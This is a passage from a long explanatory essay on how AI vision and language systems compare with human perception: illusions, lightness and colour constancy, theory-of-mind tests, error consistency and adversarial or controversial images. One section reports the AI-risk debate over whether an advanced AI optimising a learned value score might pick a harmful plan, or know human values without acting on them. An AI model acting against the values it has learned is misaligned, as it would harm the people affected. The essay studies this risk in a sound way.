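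The physical question also does not show that the models measured the lines. In 11 of the illusions, Watanabe gave some control images a real difference of 10 per cent. Haiku without thinking named the correct side in 77 per cent of these cases, and the other three settings did so in 99 or 100 per cent. But the illusion images contained no real differences, so a model could answer the physical question correctly by recognising the figure and saying "same". GPT-5 tended to do this in Sun and colleagues' test. Adding the 10 per cent difference to the illusion images would show whether Sonnet 5.5 does too.

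When falsely told that one side of a control image was larger, Sonnet usually named that side. On the illusion images, it mostly ignored the same kind of statement and named the side that the illusion makes look larger. The illusion images therefore affected Sonnet's answer more than a statement it would otherwise tend to accept, but a firmly learned description of the illusion could have the same effect.

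If a person still reports an illusion after being told the truth, that is good evidence of perception, because knowing the truth did not change the report. The same persistence is weaker evidence in a model, whose training text probably says that the equal lines still look unequal after you measure them. The model could be repeating that text.

### Networks that have never read about illusions

Networks trained only on images cannot have learned how people describe illusions. Researchers test them by comparing their outputs for two physically identical areas. If a network that estimates surface shades gives a higher value to one of two equal greys, it has made the same kind of error as a person who sees that grey as lighter.

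In *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, Corney and Lotto (2007) trained small networks to estimate the reflectance of surfaces in artificial scenes with uneven lighting. The networks were accurate but made errors that resembled human illusions. Only networks trained on three-dimensional scenes were subject to White's illusion, in which identical grey bars among black and white stripes appear to differ in shade.

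Networks trained for other tasks have shown similar effects. Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues reviewed the field in 2020 in *Color illusions also deceive CNNs for low-level vision tasks*. A network trained to predict video had reproduced illusions of motion, and one trained to recognise objects had reproduced the Müller-Lyer illusion. The researchers also trained their own networks to remove noise or blur from photographs. In about 80 per cent of cases, simple networks shifted the brightness of equal greys in the same direction as people do. In deeper networks, the shifts were tiny and mostly not in that direction.

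The simple networks had learned to compare each point with its surroundings. An invented formula for sharpening a blurred picture shows how this could create an illusion:

output = patch + 0.2 × (patch − surroundings)

On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the formula gives a grey patch of 0.5 a value of 0.42 on a light background of 0.9 and 0.58 on a dark background of 0.1. It makes the same error as people, who see a grey square as darker on white than on black, although it contains nothing about lamps, shadows or surfaces.

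Illusions of motion have been harder to reproduce. Rosario et al. (2025) showed the rotating snakes illusion to several networks that estimate movement between video frames, and none of them detected the continuous turning that people see.

### Judging a grey surface in shadow

A network can share an illusion with people without using the same information. Flachot, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deep neural networks trained for estimating reflectance and illumination achieve lightness constancy*. Lightness constancy is the ability to see a surface as the same shade of grey under different amounts of light. They trained a network on about 121,000 computer-drawn scenes, giving it the correct reflectance and illumination for every point. Then they showed the network and a group of people new scenes in which one grey patch lay in shadow and another in brighter light. The people adjusted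 the second patch until it seemed to match the first in shade, and the researchers worked out the network's match from its estimates.

They scored each match as follows:

constancy = log(chosen reflectance / r₀) / log(correct reflectance / r₀)

Here r₀ is the reflectance at which both patches would send the same amount of light to the eye. Suppose the correct reflectance is 0.4 and the second patch receives four times as much light as the first, so r₀ is 0.1. Someone who chooses 0.1 has ignored the lighting and scores 0. Choosing 0.4 scores 1, and choosing 0.2 scores log 2 / log 4, or 0.5.

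The people averaged 0.32, which is low but not unusual for such plain scenes, and the network averaged 0.79. The two also relied on different cues. When the researchers made the contrast between a patch and its immediate surroundings uninformative, the people's score fell to 0.09, but the network's hardly changed. Removing the shadows from the floor made the network much worse but had little effect on people, some of whom never noticed that shadows were missing.

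A second version of the network was trained on pictures made by ray tracing, a common method of drawing realistic scenes that leaves more speckle in areas that receive less light. It achieved almost perfect constancy, scoring 0.97, but it apparently used the speckle as a shortcut for detecting shadow, although the speckle did not help people.

*A deep convolutional neural network trained for lightness constancy* reports that a similar network from the same laboratory nevertheless made the same errors as people on most of the figures tested, including grey patches on light and dark backgrounds. The exceptions were White's illusion and a checkerboard figure. An earlier network, described by Murray, Brainard and colleagues in *An intrinsic image network evaluated as a model of human lightness perception*, missed several human illusions and failed on unfamiliar pictures. How closely a network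 matches human perception therefore depends on how researchers build and train it.

When the group instead trained its system to clean up damaged pictures, the illusions disappeared, according to York University's *How AI is helping York academics understand human vision*. But Gomez-Villa and colleagues found illusions in simple networks trained for this kind of repair, so the university goes too far in concluding that illusions arise only when a system interprets what is in an image. In *A Unified Account of Lightness Illusions via Edge-Based Reconstruction of Natural Images*, networks that learned to rebuild photographs from their edges alone also reproduced lightness illusions. Richard Murray, who directs the York laboratory, says "we don't really know why" human and artificial vision are similar.

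### Finding the grey lizard

A network for judging colour came closer to people in the cues it used. *Human-aligned evaluation of a pixel-wise DNN color constancy model* tested a network that had learned to predict surface colours from computer-generated scenes. People in virtual reality memorised a grey lizard under neutral light, then had to find it among five lizards of different colours under red, green, blue or yellow light. The researchers adapted the network to the experiment's two virtual settings, an office and an outdoor landscape, and derived its choice from the colours it predicted for the lizards.

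They then disrupted one cue at a time. On their scale, 100 means that a viewer chose by the lizard's surface colour and 0 that they chose by the light reaching the eye. The table shows the average change from the normal scenes, in points:

| Change to the scene | People, indoors | Network, indoors | People, outdoors | Network, outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surfaces recoloured to oppose the light | −75 | −87 | −67 | −78 |
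| Objects added in colours that oppose the light | −21 | −37 | −11 | −64 |
| Bright object added that stays neutral | −8 | 0 | −1 | −11 |
| Colour next to the lizard kept fixed | −24 | −17 | −14 | −16 |

The network and people disagreed most when the researchers added objects outdoors. The researchers warn that the network's score is unstable in that test, because it predicted nearly the same colour for several of the lizards. The network and people agreed well on the other changes, although the network had trained only on the normal scenes and never on human answers.

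A second experiment showed a clearer difference between people and the network. Fixing the colour next to the lizard harmed people's colour constancy mainly when that colour was opposite to the colour of the light. Outdoors, the network lost almost as much when the colours were similar (25 points) as when they were opposite (28 points). According to the paper's discussion, the network showed the same pattern as people, but the results do not support this.

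### A shared problem or a shared method?

Any system that judges surfaces has to allow for the lighting. If it corrects for shadow by judging a surface to be lighter, it will probably do the same with a printed drawing of a shadow, and so make the same error as a person. This may explain why people and reflectance networks share illusions. However, the lightness experiment shows that they can rely on very different cues to detect the shadow.

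Two systems may show the same illusion without solving the same problem. The sharpening formula, for example, produces a familiar illusion without estimating any lighting. A shared illusion is therefore fairly weak evidence of a shared method. Removing cues one at a time gives better evidence. So far, these tests have shown a clear difference between humans and machines for lightness and a partial match for colour.

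Learned descriptions could explain nearly all the current evidence on vision-language models, and they are the most likely explanation for the illusions reported in control images. Perception may still contribute to the rest. These models process pictures with a separate network, which could distort equal lines or greys before any words are involved. Shinozaki and colleagues suggest examining the models' internal workings to find out whether this happens. If that network represented two equal lines as different lengths, learned descriptions could not be the whole explanation.

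### Would a network see the dress as blue or white?

No published study appears to have tested a network trained for colour constancy on the photograph of the dress. Asking a vision-language model about it would reveal little, because the photograph and the dress's true colours are so widely discussed online that the model could have learned the answer in training.

An earlier result suggests the photograph would be difficult for a network too. Flachot, Akbarinia and Schuett (2020), in *Deep Neural Models for color discrimination and color constancy*, found that their network discounted coloured light better when the light was a colour that daylight can have. The colours of the dress are among these, so such a network might attribute the blue of the cloth to the light and classify the dress as white. It might instead use the bright background to infer a yellowish light and classify the dress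 as blue. The study cannot show which would happen, because its training scenes were rooms with floating objects.

*Designing Perceptual Puzzles by Differentiating Probabilistic Programs* (2022) describes an attempt to create new pictures like the dress, using a probability model rather than a trained network. The model contained fixed assumptions about colours and light. A program searched for images that made the model infer colours as far as possible from the true ones, much as an attacker alters a picture to fool a classifier. The researchers expected these images to fool viewers who shared the model's assumptions, while others would see the true colours. They tested the images by asking people to report the colours of the erasers in them.

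Researchers could also use a network to test Wallisch's idea that people expect the kind of light they are used to. They could train copies of one network on the same objects, with some copies seeing them mostly in bluish daylight and others mostly in yellowish lamplight, then show them all the dress. If the first group classified it as white and the second as blue, experience of light would be enough to produce the split, at least in a machine. Training the network repeatedly on the same scenes would probably not produce it. When Flachot, Patel and colleagues trained their lightness network three times, the copies differed less from each other than people did.

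## What a passed test proves and what a strange failure disproves

Strange failures often lead people to a sweeping verdict on a system that had scored well. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A system passed a test of recognising some kind of thing, such as birds.
2. It then gave wrong answers to inputs that no person would get wrong.
3. Anything that recognised birds would have got those inputs right.
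4. The system therefore does not recognise birds, and the test was unfit to show whether it did.

Zack M. Davis describes the worry in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), an essay on adversarial examples. People may think they have taught a machine to recognise birds when it has learned "a squiggly alien set" of images that includes many obvious non-birds and leaves out many obvious birds.

Experiments can usually show that a system passed and then failed. The argument's weak point is the assumption that a real recogniser would have succeeded where the system failed, because whether that is true depends on what recognition means.

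If recognising birds means giving right answers in ordinary cases, the assumption is false. A photograph altered to fool a classifier is not an ordinary case, and the ostrich pictures did not make AlexNet less accurate on unaltered photographs.

If recognition means being right in all cases, a single failure disproves it by definition. But people don't meet this standard either, since they misjudge the lengths of the lines in the Müller-Lyer illusion. It was also already clear that passing the test could not establish perfection.

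If recognition means using the same reasons as a person, a strange failure is evidence that a system lacks it, but not proof. A system that identified a bird by its shape should not change its answer when the shape stays the same. However, it might have failed for an unrelated reason, such as having no suitable label to choose. A system with no strange failures might also use reasons quite unlike a person's.

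If recognizing a kind of thing means responding correctly wherever it can appear, then recognition is best treated as a matter of degree. An altered photograph of a bird still shows a bird, so a wrong answer counts against the system. How much it counts depends on what caused the error and how many other inputs trigger the same one.

### What a clean score proves

Suppose that a system fails on a share p of the pictures from some source. The probability that it gets n independently drawn pictures right is

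(1 − p)ⁿ

If a tester sees no failures, any value of p that would make such a clean run very unlikely is implausible. With the usual cut-off of 5 per cent, the highest plausible value is the one for which (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p when p is small, so

highest plausible failure rate ≈ 3 / n

| Pictures tested without a failure | Failure rate, with 95% confidence |
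|---|---|
| 30 | below about 10% |
| 300 | below about 1% |
| 3,000 | below about 0.1% |
| 3,000,000 | below about one in a million |

The confidence level describes how often the method leads to a wrong conclusion. If the true failure rate were 0.1 per cent or more, at most about 5 per cent of testers would see no failures in 3,000 trials.

This is a strong result for a simple test, and it holds however the system works. The same guarantee applies to a classifier that detects grass and one that detects cows if they do equally well on pictures from the same source. Someone who only needs to sort more pictures from that source has no reason to prefer either.

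The guarantee requires independent trials. Three thousand frames from 30 videos may provide little more evidence than 30 pictures, because frames from one video are alike. It also requires that the developers did not choose the system by its score on the same test. If they try 100 systems that each fail on 0.1 per cent of pictures, about five will make no errors on 3,000 pictures by luck.

The test gives no limit for pictures from any other source. A goldfish detector that had learned to detect water would still pass a test on three million pictures of goldfish in water.

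Testers can try every token in a language model's vocabulary instead of a sample. Rumbelow and Watkins tried all 50,257, so they did not have to estimate how many would fail with their prompt. But a token can appear in too many contexts to test them all. There are about 2.5 billion ways to put two tokens in a row and 127 trillion ways to put three, and most prompts are far longer. Counts of glitch tokens differ widely, which shows how much the choice of prompt and pass mark can matter.

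Testers cannot try every possible image. A colour image 224 pixels square, a common size for classifiers, consists of 150,528 numbers with 256 possible values each, so the number of possible images has more than 362,000 digits. Testers can draw a sample or search for failures, but they cannot list every failure, which Rumbelow and Watkins could do for one prompt.

### Why an exam proves more about a person

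When a student does well on an exam, people infer much more than that the student would do well on similar questions. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) explain why this inference is reasonable for human students but may not be for machines.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" treats an interpretation of a concept as a rule f that marks every relevant example as valid or invalid. One rule, f*, is correct. People misunderstand concepts in only a few ways, so a short test can rule out all the wrong rules that a person might plausibly have. The paper calls a minimal set of questions that does this a keystone.

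A haiku, for instance, has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Somebody who thinks the middle line has eight will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one question is enough to reveal the mistake. A machine might have learned a rule that no person would, such as "five, seven and five, unless the poem mentions snow". It would pass the same test unless one of the poems mentioned snow. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

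To find out how common it is, they asked seven models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models gave correct definitions 94.2 per cent of the time. When they had to use a concept they had defined correctly, they failed 40 per cent of the time both at writing an example and at editing one. They also misclassified just over a quarter of the examples they were shown, where guessing would get half wrong. GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote lines that did not fit it, and then correctly judged that they did not rhyme.

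These results show that a correct definition was a poor guide to what those models could do. They are weaker evidence that the models failed in ways no person would. Plenty of students can recite the definition of a sunk cost and still miss one in a story, so a correct definition may not be perfect proof of understanding in people either.

### When one failure outweighs a hundred passes

A similar dispute concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe or want. In one standard task, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. A child with theory of mind expects Sam to believe the bag contains chocolate. Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-3.5 passed tasks like this and argued that researchers must either accept that language models have theory of mind or doubt the tests they use on children.

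In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) made small changes to the stories. When the bag was transparent, GPT-3.5 still gave a 95 per cent probability that Sam believed it held chocolate. The figure was 98 per cent when Sam could not read, and 87 per cent when Sam had filled the bag with popcorn and written the label.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than the average score. Suppose that a machine answers 100 questions such as 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261. It would be silly to report that it has over 99 per cent mastery of multiplication, because the failure suggests that it had memorised the easy answers. Bayes' theorem shows why:

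odds that it memorised = odds beforehand × (probability of the results if it memorised / probability of the results if it has a method)

Both explanations predict the 100 easy passes, so the passes hardly change the odds between them. But a machine that had only memorised small products would almost certainly fail on the large one. If a machine with a general method would fail on it only 5 per cent of the time, the failure multiplies the odds of memorisation over a general method by about 20.

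The result depends heavily on that 5 per cent. Most people who know long multiplication would also get 213 × 261 wrong if they had to answer at once without paper. If 95 per cent of them would fail, the same wrong answer multiplies the odds by only 1.05 and is very weak evidence. One failure can outweigh a hundred passes, but only if a system with the ability would probably have succeeded.

Later research on theory of mind has found both kinds of weakness. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models such as GPT-4 pass one classic task but sometimes fail reworded versions, and that the originals were probably in their training text. It also describes research that traced many of the errors to gaps in the models' knowledge of how the world works rather than to a failure to represent beliefs. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (2024) found that models did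 significantly better when the story spelled out inferences that people make for themselves. GPT-3.5's failures were real but may have come partly from not working out what a person can see through a transparent bag.

A test that a model passes by a trick may still be a good test for children. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, illustrate this with the mirror test, in which an animal or child with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. Touching the forehead suggests that it recognises itself. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass, but this would not show that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for children.

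This undermines the last step of the argument from strange failures. A test can suit one kind of test-taker and not another, because it relies on assumptions about how the test-taker might go wrong. Hu and colleagues also suggest that researchers who agree on the results still disagree about theory of mind because some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, while others ask whether it reaches them in the same way.

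### How much each kind of failure counts

The failures described so far have several causes, which do not count equally against recognition:

| Cause | Example | What the failure counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Input never trained on | A glitch token | Recognition of that input, and little else |
| Ambiguous input | The dress | Nothing, if the input fits more than one answer |
| Misplaced boundary | The concentric spheres | Being right in all cases |
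| Wrong cue | A cow missed on a beach | Recognition in general, because the passes may have relied on the same cue |
| Usually sound assumption | Equal greys that differ in a painted shadow | Very little, because the assumption is normally right |

A model that cannot repeat " SolidGoldMagikarp" does not recognise that string, but this is no reason to doubt that it recognises "bird". Relying on the wrong cue is more serious because it changes the meaning of the model's earlier successes. If a classifier detects cows by the grass around them, its correct answers are evidence only that it recognises grass. Few classifiers rely so completely on the background. The best network in Xiao and colleagues' experiment still recognised most objects on random backgrounds, so it must have used the objects as well.

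A wrong cue differs in degree from a usually sound assumption, and how much depends on where people use the system. On a farm where every cow stands in a field, using grass to recognize cows might do no harm.

The same failure can also have different causes. Some adversarial examples, such as Nakkiran's, seem to exploit a misplaced decision boundary, while others use faint patterns that do predict the label. To people, both kinds look like unchanged photographs with absurd labels, so we can't tell from the failure alone what it is evidence against.

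### People fail too

Critics of machines often compare them with an ideal person. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner calls this bias "anthropofabulation", in which researchers examine the machine's score sceptically but judge the machine against an inflated idea of human ability. Real people misspeak and misread, and some see a blue dress as white.

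Cognitive scientists deal with such lapses by distinguishing what a system knows (competence) from what it does (performance). A native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Firestone (2020) argues in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that researchers should apply the same distinction to machines.

Developmental psychologists already do this with infants, who drop their toys as if they did not know that things fall. They might drop them because they control their hands poorly, so researchers tested them with a kind of puppet show instead. Infants stared longer at objects that seemed to float without support, which suggests that they did know that things fall.

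A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees raised near English speakers do not learn to speak, but this might be because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky instead. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which is better evidence that chimpanzees lack the ability to learn language.

Firestone describes a case where a fairer test removed an apparent difference between people and machines. People can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch of a photograph, but their accuracy collapses if the patch gets slightly smaller. When networks were tested on the same patches, their accuracy declined gradually, which suggested that they recognised things in a fundamentally different way. But the researchers had chosen those patches to suit people. When another team chose patches that suited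 the networks, their accuracy collapsed too.

Other differences remained. In one experiment, nine networks had to learn whether two simple shapes were the same or different, and they performed at or barely above chance. On one of these problems, people needed about six examples, while the best network was still near chance after a million. Firestone took this as a real gap in ability, since the task was simple and people and networks chose between the same two answers. Those networks are now outdated, but much newer models can still do badly at comparisons, as GPT-5's poor score on Sun and colleagues' altered control figures showed.

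Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, complain that researchers apply the distinction to language models in only one direction. Researchers are quick to suspect that a model succeeded without competence, but rarely ask whether a model that failed might have it. In one comparison, people did better than models at matching verbs to their subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

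They also argue that a system need not work as people do. A machine that has learned a general method for addition can add, even if no person would use that method, whereas one that has memorised a huge table of sums cannot, because it fails on any sum outside the table. If they are right, a system can recognise something without using a person's reasons, although unfamiliar reasons make its failures harder to predict.

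This defence can excuse any failure, so whoever blames an obstacle should name it, remove it and see whether the system then succeeds. The explanation of glitch tokens passes this test, because models could handle most of the strings once GlitchPatch had split them into familiar pieces. The excuse that a classifier must choose from a fixed list of labels has less support, because people who had to choose from 48 labels for a fooling image rarely picked the one the classifier had chosen.

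Retraining a network is a poor way to test whether an obstacle was hiding an ability it already had. Firestone points out that networks came to classify by shape after training on pictures in which texture no longer helped, and concludes that they had been able to do so before the training. But retraining changed the weights, so the result doesn't show that the original network had this ability, just as learning Mandarin from lessons doesn't show that an English speaker understood it before. The experiment shows only that a network of that design can learn to classify by shape.

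The strongest reply to "people fail too" is that they fail in familiar ways. *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025) observes that human errors cluster. Someone who gets one calculus problem wrong will probably get others wrong, will do worse when tired, and will often admit to not knowing. Societies have built safeguards around these patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers, and hospital staff mark the correct limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards. A language model, by contrast, may make an absurd mistake on an easy question and sound just as confident as when it is right.

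AI errors cluster in ways that experience with people would not lead anyone to expect. Glitch tokens cluster among strings that were rare in training, and shortcut errors cluster where objects appear against unfamiliar backgrounds. Schneier and Sanders therefore go too far when they write that AI errors show no clustering around particular topics. They also note some similarities between models and people, such as that small changes in wording can alter both a model's answer and the results of an opinion poll.

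Human failures are also better documented. Scientists have studied the Müller-Lyer illusion for over a century, and what they learn from one group of people usually applies to the next. But two models with the same vocabulary can have mostly different glitch tokens, so a list of one model's faults may not apply to its successor. An employer or a hospital can plan only for weaknesses it knows about, so a machine's failures are not harmless just because people fail too.

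### Rare failures and search

Davis disagrees with another defence, which is that failures such as adversarial examples are too rare to matter if a classifier works on the pictures that people naturally take. Davis's practical objection is that many systems receive input from people who may want to fool them. Davis thinks it matters more that these failures show how little developers understand about what they have built.

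For many uses, the defence is sound. If a program that sorts holiday photographs makes one mistake in a million, its owner will probably never notice. The position changes when somebody searches for failures, or searches for something else and finds failures by accident. The probability of meeting at least one failure among n independent candidates is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the failure rate is one in a million, a search through 3 million candidates has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. A test of 3 million pictures would have the same chance of exposing such a fault, by the same calculation that gives the rule about clean scores.

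A search can also make rare errors common among its results. Suppose that engineers use a recogniser to look for safe designs among 3 million random ones. One design in 10,000 is safe, and the recogniser accepts all of these, but it also wrongly accepts one unsafe design in a million. The engineers will get about 300 safe designs and three unsafe ones, so 99 per cent of the results are good. If only one design in 10 million is safe, they should expect 0.3 safe designs and still three unsafe ones. About 91 per cent of the accepted designs will then be mistakes, although the recogniser's error rates have not changed.

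The problem gets worse if the engineers take only the design with the highest score. An unsafe design that fools the recogniser may score higher than any safe one, just as some fooling images got more confident labels than real photographs. The search will then return the unsafe design even if there are hundreds of safe ones. Searches can also find errors much more efficiently than random trials. On the concentric spheres, a deliberate search found errors that 20 million random points had missed.

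Rare failures therefore matter little when a system judges whatever happens to arrive, and a great deal when its score guides a powerful search.

### Learned faces and learned values

This difference is central to a dispute about whether AI systems could learn what people value. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the field's best-known early research institute, had argued that human values are fragile, so that leaving out one could ruin the future. For example, a powerful AI that valued good experiences but not variety might fill the universe with repetitions of a single good experience.

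In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, a list of gaps in the argument that AI could destroy humanity, Grace (2022) replied that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks normal. Yet programs that learn from photographs produce realistic faces, almost none of them obviously deformed. Grace suggested that someone writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory might leave out the nose. A system that learns from examples may make neither mistake.

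Nate Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, was not persuaded. He wanted to see the image that a system rates as most face-like, and did not expect it to look human. The fooling images made for AlexNet, which came from a search for high scores, partly support his expectation.

Defenders of Grace's point answered that image generators do not maximise a score. The faces came from a system with two networks, a generator that makes images and a discriminator that is trained to distinguish them from photographs. After training, the generator alone turns a list of random numbers into a face. Setting those numbers to zero, their most probable value, produces a normal face. On this view, Soares was asking the system to do something nobody uses it for.

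The best argument for Soares's view is that people would want to use a model of human values to find the options it scores highest. Somebody who wants an excellent essay does not ask for the most typical one. If an AI compares millions of plans and carries out the one with the highest score, even rare scoring errors are likely to determine which plan it chooses. Normal-looking faces show that a system has learned what typical faces look like, but not that its scores would be reliable in such a search.

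The best argument for Grace's position is that an AI need not plan by pushing a score as high as possible. It could generate realistic plans and favour the better ones, much as an image generator produces realistic pictures that fit a description. This would keep it close to the examples it learned from, where its judgement is most reliable. But it might never find a good plan that differs greatly from anything people have tried. One of Grace's defenders reported that programs that plan this way produce less realistic plans when the score gets more weight.

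The comparison with faces has two other weaknesses. People can tell almost perfectly whether a picture looks like a face, but they cannot reliably tell whether a plan will turn out well, so their labels may teach an AI to prefer plans that only look good. A single disastrous plan might also do far more harm than one monstrous face in a million. Some critics added a serious worry that goes beyond recognition: they had never doubted that an advanced AI could learn human values, only that it would act on them.

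Davis turns the dispute into the question of whether training can remove the errors that a search would find. In 2018 Yudkowsky predicted that nobody would have a competitive way to train networks without such "squiggles" by the time people tried to build AI as capable as humans, and that more computing power alone would not remove them. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, thought that adversarial training would probably work if the network and its training data were large enough.

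Two experiments that Davis describes support Christiano. Madry and colleagues adversarially trained a network to read handwritten digits. Attacks large enough to fool it often made changes that a person would understand, such as deleting part of the loop of a 9 to make it a 4 or a 7.

In a similar experiment with photographs, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that changes computed to fool adversarially trained classifiers also changed what people said they saw. Random changes of the same size had no effect. The changes measured up to 30, where size is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. Two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 on this scale. People saw each picture for up to 0.8 seconds.

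Davis tentatively concluded that "ironing out the squiggles" may be feasible. A commenter replied that adversarial training only treats the symptoms. To use it, developers must specify which changes an attacker can make and know the right answer for each altered input. That is fairly easy for small changes to a photograph, but nobody knows how to do it for every plan a powerful AI might consider.

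The evidence since then leaves both predictions open, but it does not show that the problem is nearly solved. Even in 2026, most classifiers trained to resist attack were far less accurate on slightly altered photographs than on unaltered ones. Christiano could still argue that the networks and training sets were too small.

Gaziv and colleagues' result comes fairly close to the demonstration Soares wanted, because a search for a higher score produced pictures that also looked more like the target to people. But each search started from a real photograph and had to stay close to it, whereas Soares meant a search without limits. Nobody has run that search on a human brain. The image that most strongly activates a person's face detection might not look like an ordinary face. The exaggerated features of cartoon characters may be a mild example.

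## Tests that reveal more than a score

A perfect score puts an upper limit on how often a system is likely to fail on pictures from the same source as the test. But two systems with the same score can fail on different pictures and for different reasons. Researchers can learn more by comparing the systems' errors, by building pictures that expose differences between systems, or by asking the same easy question in several forms.

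### Comparing errors picture by picture

Suppose a person and a network each name 100 pictures and get 90 right. If they get the same ten wrong, they may find the same things difficult, but if they get different ones wrong, they probably work in different ways. In *Beyond accuracy*, Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) introduced a measure of this overlap in errors, called error consistency.

They first count how often two observers agree, meaning that both are right or both are wrong. Some agreement would occur even if their errors were unrelated. If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂, then

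expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

For two observers who are each 90 per cent accurate, this is 0.81 + 0.01, or 0.82. Error consistency, written κ (kappa), compares the observed agreement with this figure:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

| Errors of two observers, each with 90 of 100 right | Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
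|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No errors in common | 80 | 20 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| Unrelated errors | 81 | 18 | 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| Mostly the same errors | 88 | 4 | 8 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Exactly the same errors | 90 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) gives an interpretation of κ for observers with equal accuracy. A κ of 0.78 would result if one observer copied the other on 78 per cent of the pictures and answered independently on the rest.

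Geirhos and colleagues compared people with 16 standard networks trained on ImageNet. On the 2018 experiment's pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, κ averaged 0.33 between two people but only 0.07 between a person and ResNet-50. They also tested CORnet-S, a network inspired by the primate brain that had set a record on a benchmark for brain-like vision. Its κ with people was also 0.07, slightly lower than that of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Its κ with ResNet-50 was 0.71, which means the two networks made mostly the same errors despite their very different designs.

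Later models have come closer to people. In the LAION-C tests, the best models matched people's accuracy on strangely distorted pictures, and Li and colleagues found values between 0.15 and 0.45. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) grouped distortions by how much they lowered people's accuracy, to compare errors on equally difficult pictures. Vision-language models such as CLIP and BLIP made the most human-like errors overall, but no model came close to the agreement between people.

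The most recent comparison, *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), tested 153 people and 20 vision-language models, including GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on 960 questions about pictures. Most questions had two possible answers. The models that best matched the majority of people reached an agreement (κ) of about 0.4. A single person's agreement with the majority of the others averaged 0.63 when people could read the question first and look for as long as they liked.

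People were right 81 per cent of the time under those viewing conditions, but only 67 per cent when they saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards. Six of the 20 models beat the first score, and 13 beat the second. Kang and colleagues checked 101 reports that introduced tests of this kind and found that 52 gave no human score and only one mentioned a time limit for people.

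People also disagree with one another. In *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), κ between pairs of people averaged 0.49 but ranged from 0.15 to 0.81. A model with a κ of 0.4 may therefore agree with people more than some people agree with each other.

One weakness of the measure is that observers with very different accuracies cannot have a high κ. If one is 95 per cent accurate and the other 60 per cent, they must disagree on at least 35 of 100 pictures, so κ cannot exceed 0.15. If one observer makes no errors, κ is zero however the other performs. As models approach perfect scores on ordinary pictures, researchers can therefore use the measure only on harder ones.

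Estimates of κ are also noisy. With 400 pictures, the 95 per cent confidence interval can be about 0.2 wide, roughly the gap between people and machines in an influential study from 2021. Klein and colleagues reanalysed that study and found that the gap was probably real, but the differences between similarly ranked networks were too small to be reliable. They recommend using at least 1,000 pictures per observer, difficult enough that observers get about 75 per cent right.

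Even a reliable high κ would not prove that two systems work the same way. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two programs that sort lists by different methods but always produce the same result. The measure also ignores which wrong answer each observer gave. A low κ between equally accurate observers is therefore more informative than a high one, because systems that worked the same way should find the same pictures difficult.

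### Pictures that make two models disagree

Ordinary pictures are a poor way to choose between two accurate networks, because both label nearly all of them correctly. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019), in *Controversial stimuli*, made pictures on which two networks disagreed and asked people what they saw. People cannot agree with both networks, so each picture is evidence against at least one of them as a model of human vision. The researchers don't need to know the right label in advance.

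To make a picture that network A reads as a 7 and network B as a 3, a program starts with random static and changes the pixels to raise a score. The score is the smallest of four numbers:

- the probability that A gives to 7
- 1 minus the probability that A gives to 3
- the probability that B gives to 3
- 1 minus the probability that B gives to 7

Suppose that model A gives a picture a probability of 0.9 of being a 7 and 0.1 of being a 3, while model B gives it 0.2 and 0.8. The score is the smallest of four numbers. Two come from A: its probability for 7, and one minus its probability for 3, which are both 0.9. The other two come from B: its probability for 3, and one minus its probability for 7, which are both 0.8. The score is therefore 0.8. If B gave the same probabilities as A, B's two numbers would both be 0.1, and so would the score. The researchers used pictures that scored at least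 0.75.

The researchers tested nine digit-reading networks this way. Thirty people looked at 720 of the controversial pictures and 100 ordinary digits, and rated how likely each picture was to contain each digit. When the program set two ordinary classifiers against each other, the resulting pictures usually looked meaningless to people, so both networks were wrong.

The network that best predicted people's ratings had learned what pictures of each digit look like, and it scored each digit by how well it could account for a given picture. When the program made pictures on which this network and an ordinary classifier disagreed, people almost always saw the digit that this network identified. But on ordinary digits, it predicted people's ratings less well than the ordinary classifiers did. A test that used only ordinary pictures would therefore have ranked it below networks that did worse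 on the controversial ones.

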